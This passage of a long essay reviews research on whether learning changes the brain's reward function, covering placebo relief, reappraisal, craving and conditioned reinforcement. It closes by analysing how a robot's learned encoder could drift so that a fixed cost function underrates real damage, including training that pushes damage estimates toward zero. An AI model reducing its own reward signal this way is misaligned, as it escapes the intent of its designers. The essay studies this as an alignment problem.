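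Pain ratings rose by about 14 points when people tried to increase the pain and fell by about 13 when they tried to reduce it, compared with passive experience. The NPS, the brain pattern that tracks nociceptive input, rose strongly with temperature but did not change significantly with how people thought about the pain (p = 0.90).

A calculation like the one for the placebo cream shows how much of the effect a change in the incoming signal could explain. In the study's regression units, heat raised ratings by 22.10 and the NPS by 2.41, while self-regulation changed ratings by 14.02. If self-regulation worked entirely by changing the incoming signal, the NPS should have changed by about 1.5 (14.02 / 22.10 × 2.41). It changed by 0.05, with a margin of error of roughly 0.8. A change in the incoming signal therefore cannot explain the whole effect, and the best estimate is that it explains almost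 none of it.

The change in thinking did affect activity in the nucleus accumbens, although temperature did not. Activity there rose when people made the pain milder and fell when they made it worse. Higher accumbens activity went with higher activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that helps assess value, which in turn went with lower pain ratings. The statistical model worked in that order but not with the two regions reversed. This differs slightly from the standard view that prefrontal regions control the striatum, which includes the accumbens. But the experimenters controlled only the heat and the instructions, so they inferred the order of activity in the two regions from correlations.

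This is a better candidate for a mapping change than most of the placebo results, because the signal stayed the same while something related to value changed. However, imagining a warm blanket is itself pleasant. The accumbens may have responded to the imagined blanket while the burn felt just as bad, and the rating may have reflected the sum of the two.

The ratings give some support to the idea that reappraisal adds something pleasant or unpleasant to an unchanged pain. They shifted by about the same amount at every temperature. If reappraisal had reduced the badness of pain by a fixed proportion, it should have taken more points off a severe burn than off a mild one. However, the same pattern would appear if people simply moved all their ratings in the direction the experimenters had asked for.

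### Calming the response to a cue for money

*Regulating the expectation of reward via cognitive strategies* (Delgado, Gillis and Phelps, 2008) tested whether people could reduce their anticipation of a reward. Fifteen participants saw a blue or a yellow square for four seconds. One colour meant they might win $4, and the other meant they would win nothing. Before each square, a written instruction told them to think either about what the square meant, such as a possible reward, or about something calming in nature of the same colour, such as the ocean for blue.

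The researchers measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly with excitement. It was higher for the money square than for the other square, but the difference was much smaller when people were thinking about nature. Activity in the striatum showed the same pattern. In the left striatum, the response to the money square fell by about 0.6 times the standard deviation of each person's change (calculated from t = 2.35 with 15 people), and the response to the other square did not reliably change.

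Thinking about the ocean is closer to distraction than to reappraisal, since it does not give the money a new meaning. Delgado and colleagues say they used a more general kind of imagery because a plain square offers little to reinterpret. They also told people in the comparison condition to think about the reward, which may have made them more excited than usual. The experiment shows that what people think about affects their response to a cue for money, but it does not show how much they can reduce the response they would have had without instructions.

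### Thinking about cigarettes now and later

Craving gives people more to reinterpret, because a cigarette has both immediate pleasures and long-term harms. In *Prefrontal–Striatal Pathway Underlies Cognitive Regulation of Craving* (2010), Kober and colleagues showed smokers pictures of cigarettes and tempting food. On some trials they thought about how good it would feel to consume the item now, and on others about the long-term consequences of consuming it repeatedly. According to Live Science, the 21 smokers reduced their cravings for both cigarettes and food by about a third.

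The abstract, which Bownds (2010) reproduces, reports more activity in several prefrontal regions and less in the ventral striatum, the amygdala and the ventral tegmental area. People whose craving fell more had a larger drop in ventral striatum activity and a larger rise in activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe. After the researchers controlled for striatal activity, prefrontal activity was no longer related to craving. This fits the standard model well, but 21 people is a very small sample for analysing individual differences.

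Nickel-Grenke, Wüllhorst and colleagues (2026), in *Regulation of Craving*, repeated the task with 68 male smokers asked not to smoke or eat for three hours beforehand. They registered the project before analysing the data. Each man saw 50 pictures of cigarettes and 50 of high-calorie food, half with each instruction, and rated his craving from 1 to 5. Thinking about later consequences lowered craving by d = 1.72 for cigarettes and d = 1.62 for food. Effects this large mean that nearly everyone reported less craving, but not that the craving nearly disappeared.

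Before the task, about half of the men had held a hand in ice water while an experimenter watched them and pretended to film them. This stress did not detectably weaken their control over craving. In the unstressed men, the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex were less active when they thought about later consequences, as in the original study. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was more active, but this effect was small, and another prefrontal region that Kober and colleagues had implicated showed no reliable change.

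A differently worded instruction produced a similar result. Ghahremani (2018) asked young smokers to respond to smoking cues as though the cues were "close" or "far", and activity in the ventral striatum and medial prefrontal cortex was lower after the "far" instruction.

All these experiments compare an instruction that should weaken craving with one that may strengthen it. Suppose a smoker's ordinary craving is 3, and that it rises to 4 when he thinks about the pleasure of smoking and falls to 2.5 when he thinks about lung disease. The experiment would record a fall of 1.5, although thinking about disease lowered his craving by only 0.5. Nickel-Grenke and colleagues recognise this problem and cite a study in which cocaine users craved more when they thought about immediate pleasure than when they responded naturally. They also cite an experiment in which weak electrical stimulation that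 suppressed the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex made both instructions harder to follow. The region may therefore help people imagine whatever they are told to imagine, rather than specifically restrain desire.

### A test of the prefrontal model with 2,175 people

Most reappraisal research uses unpleasant photographs, and Sicorello and colleagues combined 40 brain-scanning datasets of this kind, with 2,175 participants. In the usual task, people either view a photograph naturally or reinterpret it to feel less upset, then rate how bad they feel. Average activity in the standard regulatory networks was almost unrelated to the improvement in ratings, with a correlation between -0.03 and 0.03. If prefrontal control produces the benefit, people with a stronger prefrontal response during reappraisal might have been expected to improve more. People whose amygdala activity fell more reported slightly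 more improvement, but the correlation was only 0.08, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation between people.

These comparisons between people do not directly test what happens within one person. Someone's prefrontal cortex could reduce their distress every time they reappraise, even if people with more prefrontal activity were no better at it. Sicorello and colleagues also found that people who respond strongly in one brain region tend to respond strongly everywhere, for reasons that may have nothing to do with emotion. This makes it very hard to detect the expected pattern of high prefrontal and low amygdala activity in the same people.

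A further analysis of the four largest samples (730 people) avoids this difficulty by comparing each person's responses in the two conditions. The amygdala responded to unpleasant photographs (d = 0.16), but reappraisal did not reduce its response (d = 0.01, with strong statistical support for no effect). A brain pattern that other researchers had trained to detect negative feeling rose further during reappraisal (d = 0.15), although it should have fallen if reappraisal reduced negative feeling. The regulatory network was active both when people looked at the photographs and when they reinterpreted them.

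The prefrontal model is therefore poorly supported for unpleasant pictures, even though people consistently say that reappraisal helps. Sicorello and colleagues suggest that reappraisal may change the quality of an emotion, or whether it is pleasant or unpleasant, without making the picture much less important to the viewer. The craving studies are not directly affected, because they measured different regions and the lower striatal activity has now been replicated, but they have received much less scrutiny.

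### Whether people rate what the experimenter expects

Participants in these experiments know from the instructions which way their ratings are supposed to move. This makes the desired answer more obvious than it was even in the placebo studies. A person who has just spent 12 seconds trying to make a burn feel milder may be reluctant to say that it didn't work.

*Emotion regulation or dual task?* (2026) compares participants' ratings with the late positive potential, an electrical response at the scalp that grows larger when people see emotional pictures. Participants tried to strengthen their emotions on some trials and weaken them on others, and their ratings changed as instructed. But the electrical response fell in both cases, even in the people who reported the greatest control over their emotions. The effort of following any instruction may have drawn attention away from the picture.

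This result changes how we should interpret many earlier studies. *Mapping the Digital Mind*, a 2026 meta-analysis of 14 studies with 824 people, found that reappraisal lowered the late positive potential by d = 0.65. If trying to feel more emotion also lowers it, this drop is not good evidence that people feel less. The estimate also needs caution because the 14 results are suspiciously similar. The usual measure of variation between studies would be about 13 from chance alone, but here it is 0.93.

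Pain research has produced a similar mismatch. *The dynamics of pain reappraisal* reports an experiment in which people who tried to increase their pain rated it as more intense and more unpleasant, but the brain's response increased in only one region. The researchers suspect that participants gave the ratings they thought were expected, and cite studies in which people who did not know the goal reported less change.

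Woo and colleagues argue against dismissing their result as a bias in how people chose a rating. They note that activity in the accumbens and its connection to the prefrontal cortex predicts which patients with recent back pain will develop chronic pain. This shows that the pathway matters outside the laboratory, but not that it was changing pain during their experiment. The direction of the accumbens response is better evidence. Both instructions required effort, yet activity rose with one and fell with the other, so the strain of doing two things at once cannot explain the response. Politeness is also unlikely to explain the skin conductance results of Delgado and colleagues, although distraction could explain them.

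Researchers could estimate the bias more directly by asking a separate group to imagine using each strategy and predict how they would feel, as *In (visual) search for a new distraction* describes. If these predictions differ from the ratings of people who used the strategies, expectations alone are a poor explanation for those ratings. Until pain and craving studies include such checks, the most reasonable view is that reappraisal has a real effect but the ratings exaggerate it.

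### Predictions and the rewards that follow them

In the money and craving experiments, the brain scans measured responses to cues, such as a blue square or a photograph, rather than to the rewards themselves. A weaker response to these cues could mean that the value function, V, gave a lower estimate, while the money or the cigarette would have been just as rewarding when received.

The prediction error at the moment of reward can help distinguish these possibilities. Suppose a square leads to $4 half of the time and receiving the money has a reward r of 4. The expected reward V is then 2. If nothing follows the money, the prediction error on receiving it is r − V.

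| What reappraisal halves | V at the cue | r when the money arrives | Error on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| The prediction only | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| The reward only | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Winning the money should be a more pleasant surprise for someone who had only lowered their expectations, and a less pleasant one for someone who had made money less rewarding. Delgado and colleagues report the response to the squares but not to the winnings, so we can't tell from their results whether the second row or the fourth applies.

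In *Cognitive Strategies Regulate Fictive, but not Reward Prediction Error Signals*, Gu, Kirk and colleagues (2013) did examine outcomes. Participants made a series of investments and saw what happened to the market after each one. The reward prediction error could affect their next investment, and so could a "fictive" error, which reflects what a person could have gained by investing differently. For example, a cautious investor who makes $5 when a bolder investment would have made $10 has missed out on $5. Reappraisal weakened the influence of missed gains on the next investment but left the influence of the reward prediction error unchanged.

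An unchanged prediction error fits the first row of the table and is evidence that reappraisal did not reduce the reward of money actually received. Two changes could cancel out (if V and r both fell by 1, the error would still be 2), but that would be a coincidence. The missed gains exist only in the investor's thoughts about what might have happened, so a change of thinking should affect them more than other parts of the experience. Delgado and colleagues' participants may likewise have responded less to the square because they were thinking about the ocean, without revising what they believed the square was worth.

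Craving also seems to depend on prediction. Telling a smoker to think about lung disease leads him to include a distant harm when he estimates the value of smoking. If so, people who care little about the future should benefit less from thinking about distant harms, but Nickel-Grenke and colleagues found that men who strongly preferred money sooner to more money later controlled their craving about as well as the others (p = 0.41). The money choices were hypothetical and involved delays of a few weeks at most, so they may be a poor measure of how much a man values his health in thirty years. A more useful experiment would let people smoke or eat after reappraising and measure how much they enjoyed it. If they craved the cigarette or food less but enjoyed it as much as before, reappraisal would have changed wanting but not liking.

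Prediction is a less complete explanation for pain, because the burn was present while Woo's participants were reinterpreting it. People trying to increase the pain did imagine it rising faster and faster, which could have made them dread the next few seconds. But they also imagined their skin melting, and those trying to reduce the pain looked for warmth in the sensation. These instructions change how people describe what is happening now, and the new description could be an input that alters the momentary reward without changing the function that computes it. The researchers did not ask for separate ratings of intensity and unpleasantness, so we cannot tell from the data whether the burn felt equally strong but less bad.

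### How long the change lasts

A person who has to reinterpret a burn every time it hurts is using a skill, and their reward function may not have changed. Researchers have looked for a lasting change, which would be more interesting, by showing people pictures again, this time without asking them to regulate their responses.

Some effects outlast the instruction. *The Immediate and Lasting Effect of Emotion Regulation in Adolescents* cites experiments in which they lasted at least ten minutes. Erk and colleagues (2010) found less amygdala activity 15 minutes later in healthy people but not in people with depression, according to *Bottom-Up and Cognitive Top-Down Emotion Regulation*. In *Regulating the blink*, people rated unpleasant pictures differently on a second viewing if they had reappraised them before, though an earlier study that waited 30 minutes found no difference in ratings.

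Results after a week are less encouraging. *Short- and long-term effects of emotion up- and down-regulation* reports that regulation had no overall effect on how the brain responded to the pictures a week later. The right amygdala's responses to unpleasant and neutral pictures differed more if people had previously regulated their response to the pictures. In *Should we keep some distance from distancing?*, the amygdala responded more strongly to pictures from which people had earlier distanced themselves, both after ten minutes and after a week. The same thing happened with neutral pictures, so the amygdala may have responded more strongly because people had thought harder about these pictures and remembered them better. The same paper describes a study by Hermann and colleagues in which reinterpreting pictures led to more amygdala activity a week later but less emotion, so amygdala activity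 is evidently a poor guide to how bad people feel.

Practice may make the benefit last longer. Nickel-Grenke and colleagues cite studies in which brief training in thinking about later consequences led people to snack less and smoke fewer cigarettes a day. The trained people may simply have kept using the strategy, or used it with less effort, so these results do not show that food or cigarettes became less rewarding.

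*Bottom-Up and Cognitive Top-Down Emotion Regulation* also describes a study by Denny and colleagues (2015) that comes closer to separating a new interpretation from a new reward function. Amygdala activity stayed lower for pictures that people had reappraised four times than for pictures they had reappraised once or never, including new ones. If practice had made unpleasant sights less bad in general, amygdala activity should have been lower for the new pictures too. The participants seem instead to have remembered a better way of interpreting the particular pictures they had repeatedly reappraised.

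## What changed in each case, and whether the reward function did

Most of what people and animals learn in the six cases is specific to one treatment, flavour, cue or exercise, just as a new interpretation of an unpleasant picture is specific to that picture.

| Case | What is learned | How long it lasts | At will? | Change the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo pain relief | That a treatment or place brings relief | At least a week in mice, sometimes longer in people | No | Input change, with some prediction and report change |
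| Acquired tastes | That a flavour is safe, nourishing or a sign of illness | Often years | No | Input or prediction change; possibly a mapping change in disgust after illness |
| Hunger and salt appetite | What a food is worth in a given bodily state, and which cues precede it | Until new experience contradicts it | No | Prediction change, sometimes state change |
| Meditation | How to direct attention and enter states of absorption | Mostly while meditating, perhaps longer after years of practice | Yes | Input or state change |
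| Biofeedback | Which thoughts or bodily actions move the reading | The skill can outlast the display, but the effect needs continued effort | Yes | Input or state change |
| Reappraisal | A new interpretation of a sensation or cue | Usually minutes, longer for a picture reinterpreted several times | Yes | Input change for pain, prediction change for craving, report change in both |

Most of the changes people can make at will end when they stop trying, and none of the changes that last for years can be made this way. LeCun's fear of collapse concerns an agent that permanently alters its reward function by trying to increase its reward, which none of the six cases clearly shows. Long-term meditators might be an exception, but nobody has yet shown that they rate pain differently because of their practice.

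No case establishes that the reward function itself changed, either. Researchers disagree about whether this is because the function is fixed or because they have defined it too narrowly.

### An innate system that reads learned predictions

Byrnes holds that the core is almost entirely fixed. On this account, the "learning subsystem" makes up more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its output is useless at first and improves with experience. The rest is the "steering subsystem", mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify its circuits, which send the reward signals that train the learning subsystem. In one of Byrnes's deliberately simple examples, a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and a person's rewards gaining status, although the cortex may learn similarly in both.

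Some anatomical evidence fits this division. The hypothalamus and brainstem have far fewer neurons than the cortex but more types of neuron, as one would expect if they consist of many small circuits with different jobs. But a specialised circuit can still change with experience.

Genes cannot connect an innate circuit directly to the idea of salt, because each brain stores that idea in different neurons. In Byrnes's preferred solution, a separate predictor learns which patterns of activity in the cortex come just before a salt signal from the tongue. Once trained, the predictor also responds when a rat sees a lever that used to precede salt, or thinks about salt. The innate circuits combine its narrow prediction with the body's need for salt.

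In a correction to the original essay, Byrnes adds that the circuit should reward an increase in the prediction rather than its level. Suppose a rat is short of salt. Its prediction of salt rises from 0 to 0.6 when it sees the lever and to 1 when it decides to approach, so it receives rewards of 0.6 and then 0.4. If it abandons the plan and the prediction returns to 0, it loses 1. The rewards and the loss cancel, so the rat gains nothing by repeatedly imagining salt and forgetting it. Dayan's model of taste relies on the same kind of cancellation.

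Innate circuits can also act on a prediction before the event occurs. In Byrnes's example, the steering subsystem usually matches its release of digestive enzymes to a learned predictor's output. It overrides the predictor if food arrives and there is too little enzyme, or if enzyme production has continued for a long time without food. Each override gives the predictor an error to learn from.

The early drop in the activity of hunger neurons, which lasts only if the gut then detects food, fits this pattern. The rule for responding to a prediction of food could stay the same throughout a mouse's life while it learns which sights and smells predict food.

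Placebo relief could work in a similar way. Let s be the strength of a burn and p the learned prediction of relief, from 0 to 1, and suppose that an innate rule allows the prediction to remove up to 40% of the burn's badness:

r = −s(1 − 0.4p).

A burn of strength 7 has a reward of −7 if the person predicts no relief (p = 0) and −4.2 if p is 1. Learning has changed p but not the rule that determines the reward from p and the burn's strength.

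Beliefs can change how pleasant something feels even without conditioning. In *A Domain-General Adaptation for Tribal Value-Acquisition*, Carruthers reviews experiments in which people enjoyed a wine more if they thought it was expensive, and found clean air unpleasant if they expected it to smell of body odour. Carruthers accepts that evolution has fixed the primary rewards, but argues that it also gave people a general mechanism for turning beliefs about value into feelings. The mechanism would have helped young people quickly acquire the tastes and norms of their tribe, and placebo relief would be a side effect of it.

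Carruthers thinks this mechanism is probably unique to humans, so it would not explain placebo relief in mice. Byrnes's account might explain the wine result if the price activates predictors trained by earlier experience, since expensive things have often turned out to be good. On either account, an idea can change how good the same wine feels without changing the innate rules.

The steering subsystem may not be completely rigid. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes it as "relatively static", with some plasticity. Byrnes calls it hard-wired only to a first approximation and expects it to contain rules for rewiring itself in particular circumstances. One such rule might permanently increase an animal's salt intake after repeated salt shortages.

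Byrnes distinguishes these adjustments from a learning algorithm, which could produce an astronomical number of different results depending on its input. A rule like the one for salt moves a single setting in a direction that evolution set. The result would still be a mapping change if the same amount of salt, in the same state of need, became more rewarding than before. The most detailed defence of a fixed core therefore allows exceptions to the strict assumption.

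### The argument that people learn new rewards

In a review, Rigoli argues that the exceptions are much more common. Rigoli distinguishes means, which people want because of what they lead to, from ends, which people want for their own sake. Food is an innate end, but in Rigoli's view something neutral can also become one, either because it has come before an existing reward or because people see others pursue it.

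The first route is conditioned reinforcement, in which an animal will work for a cue that used to come before a reward. Rigoli suggests that it evolved because planning is difficult. A chess player cannot calculate every line to the end of the game, and a hunter-gatherer could not work out every consequence of a hunt. Treating a useful intermediate result as an end reduces how much they have to plan. A value function also lets an agent judge a situation without calculating everything that might follow, so the usefulness of conditioned reinforcement is not evidence that it changes the reward function.

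Rigoli calls the second route imitative incentive learning. The best evidence comes from Greer and Singer-Dudek (2008), who gave children aged three to five a plastic disc after each correct response in a task. At first the discs did not improve performance. The children then watched other children receive discs, but could not see what those children did to earn them. Afterwards, the discs improved the observers' performance. Since the observers had never received anything else in connection with the discs, Rigoli concludes that they had come to want the discs for their own sake.

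That conclusion is too strong. A child who sees others being given discs might infer that the discs are a sign of success, or that adults approve of children who collect them. Either inference would make the discs a means to something the child already wanted. Rigoli raises a similar objection to other studies of imitation. To rule out this explanation, the researchers would have to convince the children that the discs brought no approval or other benefit, then see whether the children still worked for the discs.

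Rigoli also says the review is about wanting, not liking, so its reward function differs from LeCun's, which measures momentary discomfort or pleasure. If a child learned to want plastic discs without finding them pleasant, Rigoli's reward function would have changed, but LeCun's might not have.

### Working for a cue after its food has lost its appeal

Rigoli's main evidence for conditioned reinforcement is an experiment in which rats pressed a lever for a cue that used to come before sugar, even after the sugar had been paired with illness. In *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*, Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005) gave the rats the lever only after the illness, so the pressing could not have been an old habit.

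A stored value for the cue would still have the same effect as a new reward. Suppose the sugar originally had a reward of 10, so that V for the cue rose to 10. During the illness phase the rats met the sugar without the cue, so no prediction error occurred that could lower the cue's value. When a rat later presses the lever and the cue appears, the temporal-difference error, with a discount of 0.9, is

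δ = 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9.

This positive error trains the rat to press.

Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum interpret the result this way in *Preconditioned cues have no value*, and their own experiment supports the idea that rats work for a cue's stored value. They played 22 rats one sound, A, followed by another, B, and only later paired B with sugar pellets. The rats then searched the food cup more during A than during a control sound, so they had connected A with food. But they did not press a lever more to hear A than to hear the control sound, though they pressed more for B.

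In a second experiment, 15 rats had the same training in the opposite order, learning that B led to sugar before they heard A followed by B. These rats did press for A. Temporal-difference learning explains why the order mattered. If B has no value when it follows A, the error is 0 and A gains no value. If B already has a value of 10, the error is 9 and the value of A rises. The rats worked for A only if this error had occurred in training, so knowing that A was connected with food was not enough.

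Other experiments suggest that animals store a cue's value separately from what they know will follow it. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* (2015) reports that devaluing food reduces animals' approach to the place where it arrives, but not their approach to the cue. Rigoli also cites work by Rescorla in which animals learned that a light came before food, and then that a tone came before the light. After the food was devalued, they stopped responding to the light but kept responding to the tone. The tone had never come directly before food, so remembering what followed it would have helped less in updating its value.

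Rigoli accepts that conditioned reinforcement comes from stored values, but argues that these values enter the reward function when the animal makes a choice. He thinks that defining the reward function to exclude them rules out learned rewards from the start. That is a fair objection to the definition, but there is also a difference that experiments can test.

If the cue were a true reward of 10, each press would bring 10, and the rats could keep pressing indefinitely. If the cue had only a stored value, that value should fall as the cue repeatedly led to nothing. With a learning fraction of one half, it would fall from 10 to 5, then to 2.5 and 1.25, and the pressing would eventually stop. Rigoli reports that animals do gradually stop working for such cues, which favours the stored-value explanation.

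Rigoli replies that the cue may remain valuable in other places. After a conditioned response has disappeared in one experimental chamber, it can return in another. But a value function can also produce this pattern if it stores a separate value for the cue in each chamber. A learned reward might also fade by its own rule, and it would then be very hard to distinguish from a learned value. The rats' behaviour can be explained without a new reward, but it can't rule out a learned one.

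Rigoli notes that people acquire most of their values when young and largely keep them, so ethical values might seem to last better than a rat's interest in a cue. This persistence is not a good test of whether people value honesty and generosity independently of their consequences, because both continue to bring approval throughout adult life.

### Tolerance, lasting pain and stronger synapses

Drugs and injuries can change the nervous system more permanently than a laboratory cue can. In drug tolerance, the same dose has less effect after repeated use. Rigoli cites tolerance and chronic pain as examples of how experience can change the value of innate rewards and punishments, though he expects experience to adjust that value rather than erase it.

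Several processes can cause tolerance. An animal may learn to counteract the drug, as the animals did when they began warming themselves before an injection of alcohol. Regular use can also leave the body in a worse condition whenever the drug is absent. Both are state changes. The receptors the drug acts on may also become less responsive. If those receptors are part of the circuit that computes reward, the same concentration of the drug in the same bodily state would produce less reward, which would be a mapping change.

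To isolate a change in the reward function, researchers would have to wait until withdrawal was over, give the drug without its usual cues, and measure how much of it reached the brain. A lasting loss of pleasure under those conditions would be hard to explain as a learned reaction or a temporary state.

Whether a change in receptors would count as learning is less clear. Receptors can become less responsive even in isolated cells, which store nothing about when the drug arrives or what follows it. Gunawardena's *Learning Outside the Brain* treats learning as information processing and examines the controversial evidence that it also happens outside networks of neurons. A definition this broad might include some kinds of tolerance. Under a narrower definition, tolerance would show that a chemical can alter the reward function, but not that learning can. LeCun's rule excludes both learning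 and outside modification of the reward function, so a permanent change would break it under either definition.

Addiction also makes it hard to say whether the reward has risen or fallen. According to the incentive-sensitisation theory that Rigoli cites, someone in late addiction can want a drug intensely but get little pleasure from it. The drug has then become less rewarding if reward means momentary pleasure, but more rewarding if it means whatever drives the person to seek the drug. The increased wanting could also come from a change in the value function or in how the brain responds to cues, with no increase in the reward itself.

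Lasting pain sensitisation is easier to locate, at least when it begins in the spinal cord. After an injury, neurons there can respond more strongly to the same touch, and may keep doing so after the tissue has healed. This involves some of the same cellular mechanisms as memory, so it could reasonably be called learning. But the signal becomes stronger before the brain evaluates it, so the change is in the reward function's input. Chronic pain may also involve the evaluation, but the accumbens activity that helps predict it could have been different before the injury, so it does not show that pain changed the reward function.

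The stronger synapses that Chen and colleagues found in mice seem to carry a learned prediction of relief. The brain has to store the value function somewhere too, so measuring a stronger synapse does not by itself establish that the reward function has changed.

Work on another placebo circuit also suggests that the change was in the input to the reward function. In *Top-down control of the descending pain modulatory system drives placebo analgesia*, Livrizzi, Liao and colleagues (2025) adapted a human conditioning procedure for mice. The placebo suppressed nociception as well as the animals' emotional and motivational responses to pain. According to UC San Diego's *Neurobiologists Hack Brain Circuits Tied to Placebo Pain Relief*, mice trained with one type of pain also had marked relief from others. Pain in general may have become less bad, but a change in input explains this equally well,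 because descending control can damp several kinds of pain signal at once.

It is uncertain how long such relief lasts. In Migraine Science Collaborative's *A Newly Discovered Neural Circuit for Placebo Pain Relief*, Colloca points out that Chen and colleagues tested their mice for only one week, whereas placebo relief in people can last for long periods. Longer tests would be useful, but lasting relief would not necessarily be a mapping change, because predictions can also last.

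### Where the reward function begins

Anyone who wants to defend a fixed reward function can reclassify a mapping change as an input change by drawing the function smaller. Suppose a burn described as 7 used to have a reward of −7 and now has a reward of −3.5, with the body in the same condition. Because halving the signal has the same effect as halving the response to it, a defender could say that only an earlier stage has changed:

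R_new(z, h) = R_old(g(z), h), where g(z) = z / 2.

The defender then assigns g to the encoder. This works whenever the old reward function could have produced the new rewards from some input. In the extreme case, the encoder does the whole calculation and the reward function only passes on the result. Nothing could change such a function, but knowing that it is fixed would not help us predict how the agent will respond to a burn.

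A critic can exploit the boundary in the opposite way, by defining the reward function to include everything between the skin and the feeling of pain. A callus on the cook's finger would then change the function. So whether the reward function counts as fixed depends heavily on where we say it begins.

| Where the reward function begins | What counts as an input change | Does the assumption survive? |
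|---|---|---|
| At the skin or tongue | Only a different physical stimulus | No, because placebo treatments and acquired tastes refute it |
| Where sensory signals enter the brain | Changes in the nerves and spinal cord | Probably not, because beliefs about a wine can alter its pleasantness |
| At the innate steering circuits | Changes in sensation and in learned predictions | Mostly, with possible exceptions for salt appetite and taste aversion |
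| At the final output | Any change in how the brain evaluates the stimulus | Yes, but only because nothing could refute it |

Byrnes's boundary is the most useful of these, because it gives the reward function a substantial role and still allows learning to affect feelings. But it is partly circular, because Byrnes divides the brain by which parts learn from scratch, and so excludes the cerebellum from the brainstem. Learned taste aversion is a harder case, because Byrnes suspects that the brainstem or hypothalamus may store it. If researchers confirmed this and then moved the relevant neurons into the learning subsystem because they learn, the steering subsystem would be fixed by definition.

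Calling a reward "innate" can obscure whether it changes later. Evolution may explain why almost everyone likes sugar at first, but the response to sugar could still change during life.

Researchers can avoid moving the boundary after an experiment by specifying it beforehand. They need to name the neurons whose activity counts as the input, the signal that counts as the reward, and the bodily conditions that belong in h, such as nausea or salt shortage. They also need to say how long a temporary change may last before they treat it as a change in R. If learned predictions count as inputs, researchers must say where those predictions come from and be able to measure or block them. Otherwise, they can explain away any result by citing a prediction they never observed.

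A sensible boundary for the reward function is where the information used for reward separates from the information used to tell stimuli apart. Testing how well people tell stimuli apart can then help show which side of the boundary changed. The boundary will be in different places for pain, taste and hunger, and the brain may not have a single clean division for each.

### A result that would refute the assumption

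Taste aversion in rats is the best candidate for such a test, because experiments have shown disgust in rats' facial movements, and separate work suggests that rats can still judge how sweet a solution is. Researchers could count two kinds of signal as inputs, activity in the gustatory nucleus of the medulla, which receives taste signals in the brainstem, and predictions from the cortex, striatum and amygdala. The reward function would be the innate circuitry that combines these inputs with the state of the body.

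One group of rats would drink saccharin and then receive a high dose of lithium. A control group would receive both, but days apart, so they had no reason to connect the taste with the illness. After every rat had recovered, the researchers would check that saccharin still produced the same activity in the gustatory nucleus and that the rats could still tell weak solutions from strong ones. They would also give an anti-nausea drug, in case the taste made the trained rats feel sick again.

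The researchers would then temporarily silence the brain regions that supply learned predictions and run saccharin into each rat's mouth. They would also test sugar and a bitter liquid, to check that the silencing had not disabled the rats' normal facial reactions. If the trained rats stopped gaping at saccharin but still gaped at the bitter liquid, a learned prediction would be the likely cause of their disgust at saccharin, and the innate rule could be unchanged.

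If the trained rats still gaped at saccharin and the controls did not, the change would probably lie in the innate circuitry. But the gaping might be only a changed reflex, so the researchers would also have to find a matching change in the signal that trains the value function, for example in the activity of dopamine neurons. Both findings together would refute the strict assumption for taste in rats. The reward function could still be mostly fixed by evolution, with a few places where experience can alter it.

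## How a learning agent can change its reward signal while the reward function stays fixed

A robot's reward signal can change even if the code that computes it stays fixed, because the code's output depends on its input, and most of the parts that supply the input keep learning. An engineer can find that code and check that nobody has edited it, whereas researchers have to argue about where the reward function begins in a brain.

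### The same burn at a quarter of the cost

Suppose a kitchen robot has an intrinsic cost of three times the perceived damage to its body, C = 3d, where the encoder estimates d on a scale from 0 to 1. In January the robot grips a hot pan and the encoder outputs 0.8, so the cost is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. In June the robot grips the same pan at the same temperature, and its heat sensors give the same readings. But the encoder has kept learning and now outputs 0.2, so the cost is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The cost function has not changed, and the heat does as much harm to the robot's hand as it did in January.

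This can reverse the robot's decisions. If leaving the pan on the stove carries a penalty of 1, because dinner will be ruined, the robot does better to leave it there in January but to grab it in June. The critic doesn't prevent this. It predicted a penalty of 2.4 for grabbing the pan, so a penalty of 0.6 produces a temporal-difference error of −0.6 − (−2.4) = +1.8, and the robot learns that gripping hot pans is better than it had expected.

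This changes the input to the reward function. The closest human case is placebo pain relief, though a drifting encoder could reduce the penalty for every burn, not just for burns treated with a particular placebo cream.

A lower output can be correct. If an engineer had fitted the robot with tougher fingers in March, 0.2 might be the right estimate, and an encoder that still produced 0.8 would make the robot needlessly cautious. If the damage is as bad as ever, the engineer could restore the old cost by multiplying by 12 instead of 3, since 12 × 0.2 = 2.4, but that means editing the function that LeCun wants to keep immutable. The engineer would have to edit it again whenever the encoder's output for a burn changed, to keep the robot's response the same.

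### Why an encoder might drift

The most dangerous cause would be training the encoder to reduce the cost. Lowering perceived damage by 0.1 lowers the cost by 0.3, so the training would push the damage estimate towards zero whatever happened to the hand. An engineer can prevent this by keeping the cost out of the encoder's training, and LeCun's emphasis on learning by prediction is consistent with this approach.

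Training an encoder only on prediction does not particularly push it to underestimate damage, but the encoder can still drift. It learns to produce descriptions from which the world model can predict later ones, and many different descriptions may work equally well. Suppose the first number in the description stands for damage and the second for brightness. If further training swapped them, the world model could adapt and predict as accurately as before, but a frozen cost function that reads the first number would now penalise bright rooms instead of damage.

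In a discussion beneath the 2023 essay *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a commenter pointed out that LeCun's cost module receives the agent's learned description of the world rather than raw video. Byrnes replied that self-supervised learning keeps changing this description, and that it is unclear how an immutable module is supposed to read it.

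Drift can also come from what the agent happens to experience. Dupoux and colleagues describe how six-month-old infants can tell individual monkey faces apart as well as human ones, but by nine months have specialised in human faces and become less sensitive to differences between monkey faces. Similarly, a robot that is good at avoiding hot pans will rarely touch one, so an encoder trained on its daily experience might lose fine distinctions between burns, making the robot's sense of damage less reliable.

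The speed of these changes matters as much as whether they happen. Another commenter on the essay argues that mutability is a matter of degree, because even an "immutable" module learns very slowly as engineers revise it between versions of an AI system. On this view, the cost function stays reliable if the world model also changes slowly enough for the critic, the safeguards and people's understanding of the system to keep up.

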